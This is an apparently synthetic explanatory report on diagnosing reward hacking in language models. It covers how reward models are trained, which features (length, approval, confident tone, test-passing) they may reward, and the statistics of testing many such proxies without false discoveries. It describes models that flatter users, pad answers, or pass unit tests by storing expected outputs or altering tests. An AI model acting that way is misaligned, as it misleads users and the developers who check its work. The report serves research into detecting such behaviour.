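# Testing many candidate proxies when diagnosing reward hacking in language models

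## What is a candidate proxy, and how is one tested?

Reward hacking happens when an AI system gains reward in ways that do not serve the *intended objective*, which is what its developers wanted, such as correct and useful answers. In language models, it often produces answers that look better than they are because they are padded, over-confident, too ready to agree with the user, or built to pass a check. A *candidate proxy* is a feature of responses, such as their length, that the model or its reward may be tracking in place of the intended objective. Investigators who suspect reward hacking list such features and test them against data.

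### Where the reward comes from

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers estimate one from people's choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard procedure. Raters see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model* then learns from a large collection of these picks. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the score. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

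P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until the picks in the data become as probable as possible under this formula.

The language model then trains against the reward model. It writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Most set-ups also subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. If this process reaches its optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β), a known result given in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). Since β is usually a small fraction, modest gaps in score turn into large gaps in how often the model produces each response.

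Besides rewards based on human picks, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers rewards based on another AI model's judgements and "verifiable" rewards such as unit tests, the small programs that check whether code gives the right output. In every case the score captures only part of the intended objective. This hardly matters early in training, because high scores and real quality go together. Under stronger optimisation, the language model moves towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

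Reward hacking differs from overfitting, as Lambert points out. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas a model that hacks its reward has learned to score better even on new prompts, and the problem is the score itself. One of Lambert's examples is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model told a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful".

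### Seven candidates

Every plausible proxy appears alongside good answers most of the time, because otherwise it would not have earned reward. The rest of this report uses seven candidates as running examples.

| Candidate | Why it accompanies good answers | When it comes apart from them |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A user who is right should hear so. | The user is wrong and the response agrees anyway. |
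| Length | A complete answer takes more words than a partial one. | The extra words repeat or pad. |
| Formatting | Lists and headings help readers find their way through a complicated answer. | A list chops up an argument that needed connected prose. |
| Confident tone | People who know the answer tend to state it plainly. | The answer is wrong, or the evidence does not settle the question. |
| Test-passing | Correct code passes its tests. | The program stores the expected outputs, or alters the test. |
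| Citation count | A well-researched answer has sources to show. | The sources do not support the claims beside them. |
| Rater-pleasing style | Experts write with a certain vocabulary and manner, and raters like it. | The response has the manner without the expertise. |

Approval concerns the user's opinions. Rater-pleasing style concerns how a response reads to the grader, which may be a person or an LLM judge (a language model that stands in for human judgement). Test-passing arises mainly with verifiable rewards. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for spotting reward hacking, has a category for outputs that pass an automated check without genuinely solving the task.

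Some of these features enter the reward because raters favoured them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a training dataset for several widely used reward models. When only one response used list formatting, raters picked it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they picked it 54.4% of the time.

The direction of an effect is harder to guess than the table suggests. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer, a padded version of it nearly three times as long, and an incorrect answer of ordinary length. The test measured how often each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. An older model did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did worse, probably because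 their developers had overcorrected when curating the training data to remove a preference for length. Confident tone had a consistent effect across all five models. Putting a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

Citation count is another candidate proxy. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes by ordinary users of search-equipped chatbots and found that responses with more citations tended to win more votes. The association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found the opposite among researchers judging answers to scientific questions. With length and content held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in citations was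 associated with a 3.5-percentage-point lower chance of winning, and a more varied set of sources with a 1.8-point higher chance. Both studies are correlational and their raters differ, so the results need not conflict, but they give an investigator reason to look for effects in both directions.

### Proxy pursuit or plain inaccuracy

Suppose a model gives many poor answers to medical questions. One explanation is *proxy pursuit*, in which the model's departures from the intended objective consistently favour one proxy. If the poor answers are reliably longer than the questions needed, that proxy is length. The rival explanation is *miscalibration*, which here means that the model pursues the intended objective inaccurately, with errors that favour no particular proxy. Some answers might be too long, others too short, and a few just wrong. All the testing aims to distinguish between these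 two explanations.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) study a closely related question in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into a part that stays the same across attempts (bias) and a part that varies (variance). Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer, which is some reason to take miscalibration seriously as the explanation for failures on hard tasks. But the split does not show whether a model is pursuing a proxy. A model that has learned a false fact will repeat it 30 times, so its error is pure bias even though it isn't pursuing a proxy. A model that pursues length might give 30 different wrong answers, all of them too long. A model pursuing a proxy errs in the same direction along some feature across many questions, and detecting this requires measuring that feature.

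The distinction also matters for repair. Hägele and colleagues confirm that combining many attempts reduces the error that varies from one attempt to the next, but it cannot remove a bias that all the attempts share.

Bharadwaj and colleagues use "miscalibration" differently, to mean the share of response pairs on which a model's preference disagrees with the majority of human raters. A reward model that consistently favors jargon would be badly miscalibrated on their measure, although its errors have a clear direction.

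### One test of one proxy

Comparing the average scores of long and short responses is a misleading way to test whether length affects a reward model's scores, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE*. If the long responses also happen to be more accurate, or contain fewer typos, the comparison mixes those effects with the effect of length. It can show a large difference in scores even when length has no effect on them, and more data of the same kind will not fix this.

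What the investigator wants to know is how the score would change if the length changed and everything else stayed as it was. That calls for a *counterfactual pair*: two responses to one prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the candidate proxy. In practice a *rewriter*, a language model with instructions to add or remove one feature, produces the pairs. (Rewriters also make changes nobody asked for, which complicates the reading of a positive result.)

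In a hypothetical test, an investigator takes 200 prompts and prepares a short and a long response to each, with the same content. The reward model scores all 400 responses, and the investigator subtracts the short response's score from the long one's in each pair. The 200 differences have a mean of 0.15 points and a standard deviation of 1.0.

Is 0.15 more than luck? The *null hypothesis* is that lengthening a response makes no difference to its score on average, over all the prompts from which these 200 came. Even if that were true, a sample of 200 would rarely average exactly zero. The standard error measures how far the sample mean typically strays from the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for paired data, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of their number:

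standard error = 1.0 / √200 ≈ 0.071

z = 0.15 / 0.071 ≈ 2.12

The observed mean therefore lies 2.12 standard errors from zero. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a mean at least this far from zero in either direction. Here it is 0.034, which is significant by the usual convention of p < 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.29, so it only narrowly excludes zero. The p-value is not the probability that length has no effect, which would also depend on how plausible the effect was before the test.

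Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because scores vary a great deal from prompt to prompt, and subtracting within each pair removes that variation. Suppose the scores of the long responses and those of the short ones each have a standard deviation of 3.0. Ignoring the pairing would then give a standard error of 0.30 instead of 0.071, and a p-value of about 0.6 from the same scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the general point that a well-chosen analysis of a controlled experiment can detect differences several times smaller at the same significance level.

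The formula assumes 200 independent prompts. With 50 prompts and four rewrites of each, differences from the same prompt would be correlated, and the true uncertainty would be larger. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. In the length example, even a 10% increase in the standard error would push the p-value above 0.05.

Three more terms follow from the example.

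A *false positive* is a significant result for a feature that has no effect. If length had no effect, about one in twenty experiments like this one would still produce a p-value below 0.05. An investigator who then declared length a proxy would have made a false discovery.

The *effect size* is how much the feature changes the reward model's score, here 0.15 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a rater choosing the longer response 54% of the time instead of 50%. Training can magnify this small effect. If the starting model was equally likely to write two responses that differ in score by 0.15, then with β at 0.05 the fully optimised model would write the longer one e^3, or about 20, times as often as the other. Real training runs usually stop short of that optimum, but a small effect in the reward model may not stay small in the language model.

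*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. If the true effect of length were exactly 0.15, 200 pairs would give a significant result only 56% of the time. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 350 pairs. For a true effect of 0.05, the 200-pair test has a power of around 11%, so a non-significant result would provide very little evidence about whether such an effect exists. Miller recommends calculating power before running the experiment.

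Even a well-powered positive result for the reward model does not establish that the language model trained against it has learned the behavior, or that the extra points were undeserved, since people may like the longer version too. To check whether the points were deserved, Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three people to judge each of 100 counterfactual pairs per feature. Reward models and the human majority disagreed on only about 15% of pairs for list formatting, but on more than half for jargon.

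### Why investigators test a list

Suppose the length test comes out positive for a model that writes long answers. Those answers probably also contain many lists, citations and firmly worded claims, because these features tend to occur together in the responses that raters pick. Any of them could explain the behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues stress that preference data alone cannot show which one does, since many different reward functions fit the same set of picks, however large the set.

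They also show what can go wrong when developers act on one candidate alone. They trained a small language model against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty that grew with response length. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Developers who measured only length would have missed these side effects and judged the fix a success. Confidence and trivia accuracy did not change in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the side effects.

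Investigators usually test several candidates at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined five features, and *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, starts from seven predefined attributes. A longer list is more likely to include the feature responsible for the reward hacking, but each harmless feature tested has its own one-in-twenty chance of producing a significant result.

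## How does testing many proxies produce false discoveries?

Suppose an investigator tests K candidate proxies, none of which has any effect, and calls a result significant when its p-value is below a threshold a. Each test has a probability of 1 − a of correctly coming out non-significant. If the tests are independent, the probability that all K of them do so is (1 − a)^K, and the chance of at least one false positive is

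1 − (1 − a)^K.

Statisticians call this chance the *family-wise error rate*, where the "family" is all the tests the investigator counts together. The expected number of false positives is K × a. At the usual threshold of 0.05, both grow with K as follows.

| Proxies tested, none with an effect | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 7 | 30% | 0.35 |
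| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99% | 5 |

A single study can test about 100 candidate proxies. *UNMASK* (2026), an automated search for superficial shortcuts in text data, tested 95 on one subset of a reward-model benchmark.

### Correlated proxies

The formula assumes independent tests, but tests of candidate proxies are rarely independent. The seven attributes in *BiasReducer* include related pairs, such as length and verbosity, and confidence and hedging. The experiment's design can add more correlation. If an investigator compares seven rewrites of each response with the same original, and the originals happen to score a little low, all seven features will seem to raise the score. If the noise in each score is independent and has the same variance, the results for any two features have a correlation of 0.5.

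Correlation between tests leaves the expected number of false positives at Ka, because expected values add whether or not the tests are independent. But it changes how the false positives are spread across scans. If seven proxies are so closely related that their tests always agree, 95% of scans have no false positives and 5% have seven. The average is still 0.35, but the chance of at least one false positive is 5%, compared with 30% for independent tests.

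In a less extreme example, 100 proxies have no effect. If the tests were independent, about 98% of scans would contain between one and ten false positives. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, about 22% of scans would contain none, and about 5% would contain more than 20. *Variance of the number of false discoveries* (Owen, 2005) derives a variance formula that accounts for these correlations, because the formula for independent tests can be badly wrong.

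A standard correction for multiple testing can limit the share of false discoveries on average and still leave an occasional scan full of them. Kluger and Owen (2021) call this pattern "bursty" in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*. Their simulations, which included such a correction, produced severe bursts when many tests across the whole list were strongly correlated. When the correlations stayed within blocks of 100 tests, on a list of more than 22,000, the share of false discoveries stayed close to its average.

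If length, verbosity, list formatting and citation count all come out significant, a single chance pattern may have produced all four results, because the tests are related. Such a cluster is easy to misread as four findings that corroborate one another.

### What share of the discoveries is false?

Some candidates on a realistic list do affect the score, so the investigator needs to know what share of the significant results is false. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates have a real effect. With 80% power, the tests detect 8 of them on average. At a significance threshold of 0.05, the other 90 candidates produce an average of 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false positives, so 4.5 of the 12.5 discoveries, or 36%, are false. If the power is only 40%, the true discoveries fall to 4 while the false ones stay at 4.5, and 53% of the discoveries are false.

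In general, if a fraction π of the candidates is real,

share of false discoveries ≈ a(1 − π) / [a(1 − π) + power × π].

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculates the same 36% false discovery rate for a series of candidate drugs of which one in ten works. Colquhoun points out that someone who tests one drug at a time over a whole career gets the same rate, because it depends on how rare real effects are, not on how many drugs are tested at once. If half the drugs work, the rate drops to 6%.

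It matters which candidates an investigator adds to a list. At 80% power, a list of 20 candidates with 10 real proxies gives, on average, 8 true discoveries and 0.5 false ones. Adding 80 unlikely candidates, none of them real, raises the false discoveries to 4.5 and adds no true ones. A longer list is still worth having if the additions have a fair chance of including the proxy behind the reward hacking.

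When real effects are small, a larger share of discoveries are false. Suppose all 10 real proxies had effects of 0.05 points, which the 200-pair length test had only an 11% chance of detecting. The scan would then detect 1.1 of them on average, and 80% of its discoveries would be false.

Results that only just reach significance are especially suspect. In Colquhoun's simulations of well-powered tests, 76% of results with p-values between 0.045 and 0.05 were false positives when one candidate in ten was real. Even when half were real, the figure was 26%.

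### Tests that nobody counts

Even a short list of proxies can lead to many tests. An investigator who checks seven proxies separately in 20 prompt topics has run 140 tests, and at a 5% significance threshold should expect seven false positives if none of the proxies has any effect. Reporting only that the model rewards a confident tone in legal questions would leave out the other 139 tests.

Testing on several models and datasets multiplies the number of tests in the same way. Fein and colleagues evaluated five reward models, mostly on four benchmarks. Testing seven proxies on a grid of that size would again make 140 tests. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) studied only one proxy, the tendency to agree with the user, but reported 166 tests from 26 training runs. Of those tests, 77 remained significant after correction.

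One proxy can also have several measures. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses seven metrics for how models respond to a user's opinion. Two of them, the sycophancy rate and the regression rate, correlated at only 0.51 across models. *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3 among the tests in another sycophancy benchmark. An investigator who tries several such measures and reports whichever is significant has tested the same proxy several times.

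If an investigator looks at the sign of an effect first and then runs a one-sided test in that direction, instead of a two-sided test like the one for length, the false-positive rate doubles from 5% to 10%. Either direction would be easy to justify afterwards for citation count, because earlier studies found effects in both.

When a language model labels responses as confident or sycophantic, researchers also choose the model and the prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompt wordings. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive that a deliberate search could find. Even without such a search, the best models they tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, more often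 by missing a real effect than by finding a false one.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how such freedom affects the false-positive rate for a single hypothesis. They simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect, each starting with two groups of 20 observations, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave p < 0.05. The middle column below gives the proxy-testing equivalent of their choices.

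| Choice open to the researcher | A similar choice when testing length | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use either of two measures (correlation 0.5) or their average | Count words, sentences or a mixture | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first result is not significant | Generate more prompts | 7.7% |
| Adjust for a second variable, or look for an interaction with it | Adjust for prompt difficulty | 11.7% |
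| Drop one of three conditions, or keep all three | Leave out the medium-length responses | 12.6% |
| All four | All four | 60.7% |

Adding data until a result is significant is especially tempting with language models, since new prompts are very easy to produce. A researcher who started with 10 observations per group and tested again after each additional one, up to 50, got a false positive 22% of the time.

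To show that this happens outside simulations, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment and got the impossible result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The first version of their write-up left out a third song, most of the questions they had asked, and the fact that they had checked for significance after roughly every 10 participants. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each participant's father, without which the p-value was 0.33.

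Investigators also choose which data to exclude. "False-Positive Psychology" reports that, in about 30 psychology articles, cut-offs for "too fast" reaction times ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and some articles used other rules. Someone testing proxies might drop prompts that the model refused to answer, pairs in which the rewriter changed the meaning, or extreme scores. Each exclusion can be sensible, but false discoveries become more likely when the investigator picks the rule after seeing which one makes the result significant.

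Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even a researcher who runs a single test can also have a multiple-comparisons problem, if different data would have led to a different test. Imagine an investigator who suspects that a reward model gives higher scores to longer responses. The average effect is close to zero, but longer responses do score higher on open-ended questions. This seems reasonable because detail is useful there, so the investigator tests only those questions and gets p = 0.03. If the pattern had appeared only in maths problems, testing those instead would have seemed just as reasonable, because long workings look careful. The p-value is valid only if the investigator would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

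Two of Gelman and Loken's examples are studies of the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same psychology journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with all other days and reported an effect for women in general. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, left out the rest, and reported opposite effects in single and married women. Neither team had registered its analysis in advance.

Researchers often answer this criticism by saying that they had their hypothesis before they saw the data. Gelman and Loken accept that, but a general hypothesis such as "the model favours length" fits many statistical results, and the choice of which one to test can still depend on the data. They also concede that the problem would be minor with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. Reward-model tests can at least use large samples. With 20,000 pairs instead of 200, the standard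 error in the length example would shrink to 0.007 points. One in twenty tests of harmless features would still be significant, but the apparent effect would usually be less than 0.02 points, which few developers would act on. More pairs would not correct an error that the rewriter makes consistently.

Statistical corrections can account for a known number of tests, but they are much less useful for undisclosed choices, because nobody knows how many alternatives to count. Simmons and colleagues rejected corrections for this reason and asked authors instead to set the rule for ending data collection in advance, list every measure and condition, and report the results with and without exclusions and adjustments. Planning ahead does not fully solve the problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of faulty tests for code, includes a correction for analytic freedom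 but describes it as a lower bound because it covers only one kind of choice.

### Why the largest effect is usually too large

An observed effect is the true effect plus chance error. Choosing the significant results, or the largest one, favours those inflated by chance, so their estimates tend to be too high even when the effects are real. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

In the length test, a result would be significant only if the observed mean was at least 1.96 × 0.071 ≈ 0.14 points from zero. If the true effect were 0.05, every significant result in the right direction would overstate the effect by a factor of at least 2.8, and by about 3.4 on average. About one significant result in 28 would have the wrong sign.

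The exaggeration grows as power falls. In Colquhoun's simulations, significant results overstated the true effect by a factor of 1.14 at 78% power, 1.4 at 46% and 1.8 at 22%. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a more extreme case from Gelman and Carlin, in which significant results from a study with 6% power overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 and had the wrong sign 24% of the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that, in comparisons of language classifiers' accuracy, the exaggeration also grew as the test sets and the true differences became smaller.

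A scan makes this worse, because investigators focus on the proxy with the largest result. Among 20 independent proxies with no effect, there is an even chance that the largest result lies at least 2.12 standard errors from zero. The length test gave exactly that result, which is modest evidence that length matters if it was the one planned test, but is what luck alone would be expected to produce if length was the best of 20 proxies. With 100 such proxies, the even-chance threshold rises to 2.70 standard errors, or 0.19 points, so the top proxy would look stronger than length did without having any effect.

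Leaderboards have a similar problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how much selecting the top-ranked model inflates its score, by resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. In one case, the correction lowered the score by 0.9 percentage points, to 78.3%. Keeping the benchmark private would not have prevented this inflation, because it came from sampling noise.

Stricter thresholds reduce false positives, but the effects that remain significant are more exaggerated. Requiring p < 0.001 in the length test would raise the smallest significant effect from 0.14 to 0.23 points. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) makes this point about corrections for multiple comparisons, which lower the power of each test. It also shows that when power is below 50%, the confidence intervals of significant results contain the true value less often than they should.

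An inflated estimate can also make the follow-up experiment too small. Suppose the true effect of length is 0.05 but the scan estimates it at 0.17, about the average for a significant result. An investigator who plans for 80% power at 0.17 will collect about 270 new pairs, but detecting the true effect with that power would take more than 3,100. The follow-up will have only about 13% power, so it will probably miss the effect, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that length has none.

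### Two pairs per proxy

Some ready-made tools for finding proxies use very small samples. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for examining how reward models arrive at their scores. It includes a "hacking detector", a set of response pairs that differ in one feature. For each feature, the detector calculates Cohen's d, the mean difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive d means the model rewarded the feature. (In the length example, d was 0.15.) Nadaf ran the detector on two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

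| Feature | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |

A fifth feature, repetition, had only one pair. Its effect size came out as infinite in both models because one pair has no variation to divide by.

Nadaf describes the opposite signs for confidence and formatting as the cleanest contrast between the two models. The effects are well above the d of 0.8 that psychologists commonly call large, but a t-test on two pairs needs a d of about 9 to reach p < 0.05. If confidence had no effect on either model, two pairs would still give a d as far from zero as the reported values about one time in five, and the two models would show opposite signs half the time. Only the −11.92 could be significant among the eight values in the table, and eight independent tests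 of features with no effect would produce at least one false positive 34% of the time.

Nadaf warns that effect sizes from one to three pairs are unstable and calls the built-in probes "diagnostic, not statistical". He treats the results as showing only the direction of each effect, though two pairs are too few to establish even that. For reliable claims, he recommends at least 30 pairs per feature, with confidence intervals. Thirty pairs would be a great improvement, but they give 80% power only for effects of at least about half a standard deviation, which is more than three times the effect in the length example.

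## Where do lists of candidate proxies come from?

A scan can only test the proxies on its list. To compile the list, investigators copy features from earlier papers, ask a language model for suggestions, or extract features from data. Their choice of method affects how many tests they run and what share of the candidates is real. It also affects whether they can trust the p-values, because some methods pick candidates using the same scores that the tests will use.

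### Lists from earlier papers

The simplest method is to collect problems that other researchers have reported. This gives short lists, such as Bharadwaj and colleagues' five features or the seven attributes in *BiasReducer*. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes an earlier method that altered responses along 15 attributes written in advance.

A new model may not favour the features on a published list. Wang and colleagues took seven formatting features from an earlier paper and tested them on Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led a major benchmark at the time. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, the model favoured only bold text. Lists made almost no difference (0.02 points), and emojis lowered the score by 2.20 points. On 64 requests for how-to guides, however, lists raised the score by 2.30 points, an effect that testing on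 the broad mixture alone would have missed.

### Lists that a language model proposes

Wang and colleagues had a language model search scored responses for features that nobody had reported. They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and ideas for TikTok videos, and generated a set of prompts for each. Six open models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers. An LLM then read several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score, and listed features that tended to rise or fall with the score.

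Wang and colleagues inverted the reward scores before showing them to the LLM. They subtracted each score from the highest in its group, so responses scoring 3, 1 and −2 appeared with scores of 0, 2 and 5. They then asked the LLM for features that were more common in the responses that now had low scores, which were the ones the reward model favoured. An LLM asked to explain a low score looks for faults, and the investigators want to find faults that earn reward. If it had to explain a high score, it might simply list the response's merits.

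The prompt also doesn't mention reward-model bias, because Wang and colleagues thought that mentioning it would make the proposals less varied. Language models are trained on the literature about this bias, so an LLM told the purpose of the exercise could suggest length and sycophancy without examining the responses.

Proposals from different prompts often overlap, so an LLM groups them by meaning and keeps one from each group. The remaining 64 attributes per topic enter a five-round search. In each round, a rewriter adds each attribute to a sample of responses, and the investigators measure how much the reward model's scores change and how often an LLM judge prefers the altered response. They keep the attributes that best combine a high reward with the judge's disapproval, usually 16, and an LLM that has the results for these attributes writes four variations of each. The five rounds cover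 320 attributes per topic, or 6,400 across the 20 topics. At most 10 per topic go on to a separate validation test.

The variations can end up far from the original proposal. In the topic on political opinions, one sampled response contained a typo, so the first list included "minor spelling or typographical errors". Skywork-V2-8B penalised such errors by 0.40 points on average. Varying this attribute led to repeated words (−0.76 points), then to extra spacing between words (+0.91), and finally to triple spaces between words (+0.41). The judge almost never preferred the triple-spaced version. Few people would have listed triple spaces, and the first LLM could not have found them in the sampled responses, which contained none.

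Searching in rounds also seemed to make better use of the tests. Wang and colleagues compared their five-round search with a single round that tested the same number of attributes. The five-round search found stronger and more varied biases on the six topics that produced results, but the comparison is based on only one run of each.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, also use an LLM to propose candidates, but they do not show it the outcomes. They study language models that make yes-or-no decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, and look for influences that do not appear in the models' reasoning. The candidate proxies are attributes of an application, such as the applicant's gender or a formal tone, and the outcome is a decision instead of a score.

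The method turns each application into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It sorts the applications into 10 groups by their embeddings and takes three from each. An LLM reads these 30 applications, but not the decisions made on them, and proposes attributes that could plausibly affect the outcome. It also writes instructions for adding each attribute to an application, removing it, and recognising it in a model's stated reasons.

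Two filters shorten the list before any statistical test. A second LLM rejects attributes whose edits also change something else, which removed 42% of the proposals. The investigators also drop attributes that the decision-making model routinely gives as reasons, since they are looking for hidden influences. This typically leaves 30 to 190 attributes per model. The investigators can test each one on up to 2,500 applications, correcting for the number of attributes tested. The 30 applications that the first LLM read make up 1–2% of the data.

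For a reward model, the equivalent would be to show the proposing LLM a few dozen responses without their scores. The list would still vary between runs. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan task five times with one model, changing only the random seed, they found an effect of gender in all five runs and of English proficiency in four.

### Features learned from pairs of responses

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) uses a small neural network to find candidate proxies in a preference dataset, and uses an LLM only to name them.

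The method computes an embedding for each response and subtracts one from the other. The result represents how the two responses differ, but nobody can read it directly. A *sparse autoencoder* makes it readable. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. This one compresses each difference into 32 numbers, z₁ to z₃₂, and rebuilds it roughly as

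embedding of A − embedding of B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂,

where d₁ to d₃₂ are directions that the network learns and that stay the same for every pair. "Sparse" means that most of the z values must be zero. On average, only four of the 32 may be non-zero for any one pair.

This restriction makes the features useful as candidates. With only four directions to describe each pair, the network does best if every direction represents a kind of difference that recurs across pairs, such as one response having headings where the other has plain paragraphs. A positive z would mean that response A has more headings, a negative z that response B has more, and zero that they don't differ in headings.

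At this stage a feature is only a column of numbers. To name it, an LLM reads five pairs with large values of the feature and describes what sets the two responses apart. It does this five times with different examples. A second LLM then checks each description on 300 other pairs by marking which response fits it better. The method keeps the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and discards the feature if that correlation is not significant. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed this check, and 18 of those were distinct.

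The features are found and named without using people's votes. Movva and colleagues then test which ones predict the votes, holding length constant.

The names are more specific than most entries on a hand-written list. In one dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The examples suggest that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because most of the raters were politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these votes could still learn to give lower scores to responses that emphasise sustainability, even when it is relevant.

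The investigator decides how long the list is. On the same dataset, a network with 32 features produced 24 distinct ones, and one with 128 produced 72. The larger network did not predict votes any better on average across the datasets, so Movva and colleagues used 32 features.

### Lists built from errors and explanations

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts from seven known biases and uses them to provoke errors in LLM judges that choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. These errors may reveal other biases. Arcuschin and colleagues mention length, position and authority among the original seven.

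In each round, a larger "teacher" model rewrites the incorrect answers so that each displays a randomly chosen bias from the list. The judge then compares the answers and explains its choices. When it picks the incorrect answer, it has to elaborate on its reasoning, which tends to expose more of what went wrong. The teacher reads the answers and the explanation, names the bias that seems responsible, and merges it with similar ones. A new bias goes on the list if adding it to the incorrect answers in a second dataset raises the judge's error rate. The next round uses the longer list to provoke more errors, and the process runs for up to four rounds.

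Lai and colleagues eventually found between 14 and 48 new biases in each of the seven judges. The number depends on the set-up as well as the judge. In a one-round experiment, they found 12 biases in one judge with a quarter of the data and 27 with all of it. For another judge, they found 19 biases using a teacher with about 120 billion parameters and 9 using one with about 20 billion.

The rule for accepting a bias is very lenient, because any rise in the error rate is enough. If a proposed bias had no effect, the error rate would still rise about half the time by chance. For one judge, the list includes "moral licensing", which raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, or two or three answers out of 620. In later rounds, the same judge also had a 37.1% error rate on the original answers, with no bias added. Most of the other biases on its list had much larger effects.

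*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the explainer, to explain, one pair of responses at a time, why a reward model scored one above the other. The explainer first learns from about 4,800 examples written by GPT-4o. It then produces several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs, such as "restates the original equation before solving it", and a rewriter tests each explanation with two edits. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's score. Further training then favours explanations that passed both tests over those that did not.

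To turn explanations of single pairs into a general list, He and colleagues collected the explanations for 100 new pairs, grouped similar ones and had LLMs summarise the groups. This gave 15 general tendencies of one reward model, some of them harmless, such as a preference for ordered steps. In a separate search for biases, they used 50 pairs and kept an explanation only if it passed both edit tests and the reward model's preference for that pair differed from the human raters' preference. This produced six suspected biases, including padding, polished language and repeating the user's own details back to them.

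Passing both edits is limited evidence for any single explanation. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass. An edit can also change more than the feature being tested. One of He and colleagues' examples tests the explanation that the reward model favours answers that respond directly before giving context. The question is "Why can cattle fly?" The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the original answer had implied that cattle have wings, so the edit also made it more accurate.

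### What the generator has already seen

| Source of the list | Length | What the generator has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers | About 5–15 features | Results from other models, sometimes on the same public data |
| Wang and colleagues | 320 attributes per topic | Responses with their scores, then the results of each round |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Typically 30–190 attributes per model | 30 applications, without the decisions |
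| Movva and colleagues | 32 features per dataset, about 18 of them usable | Pairs of responses, without the votes |
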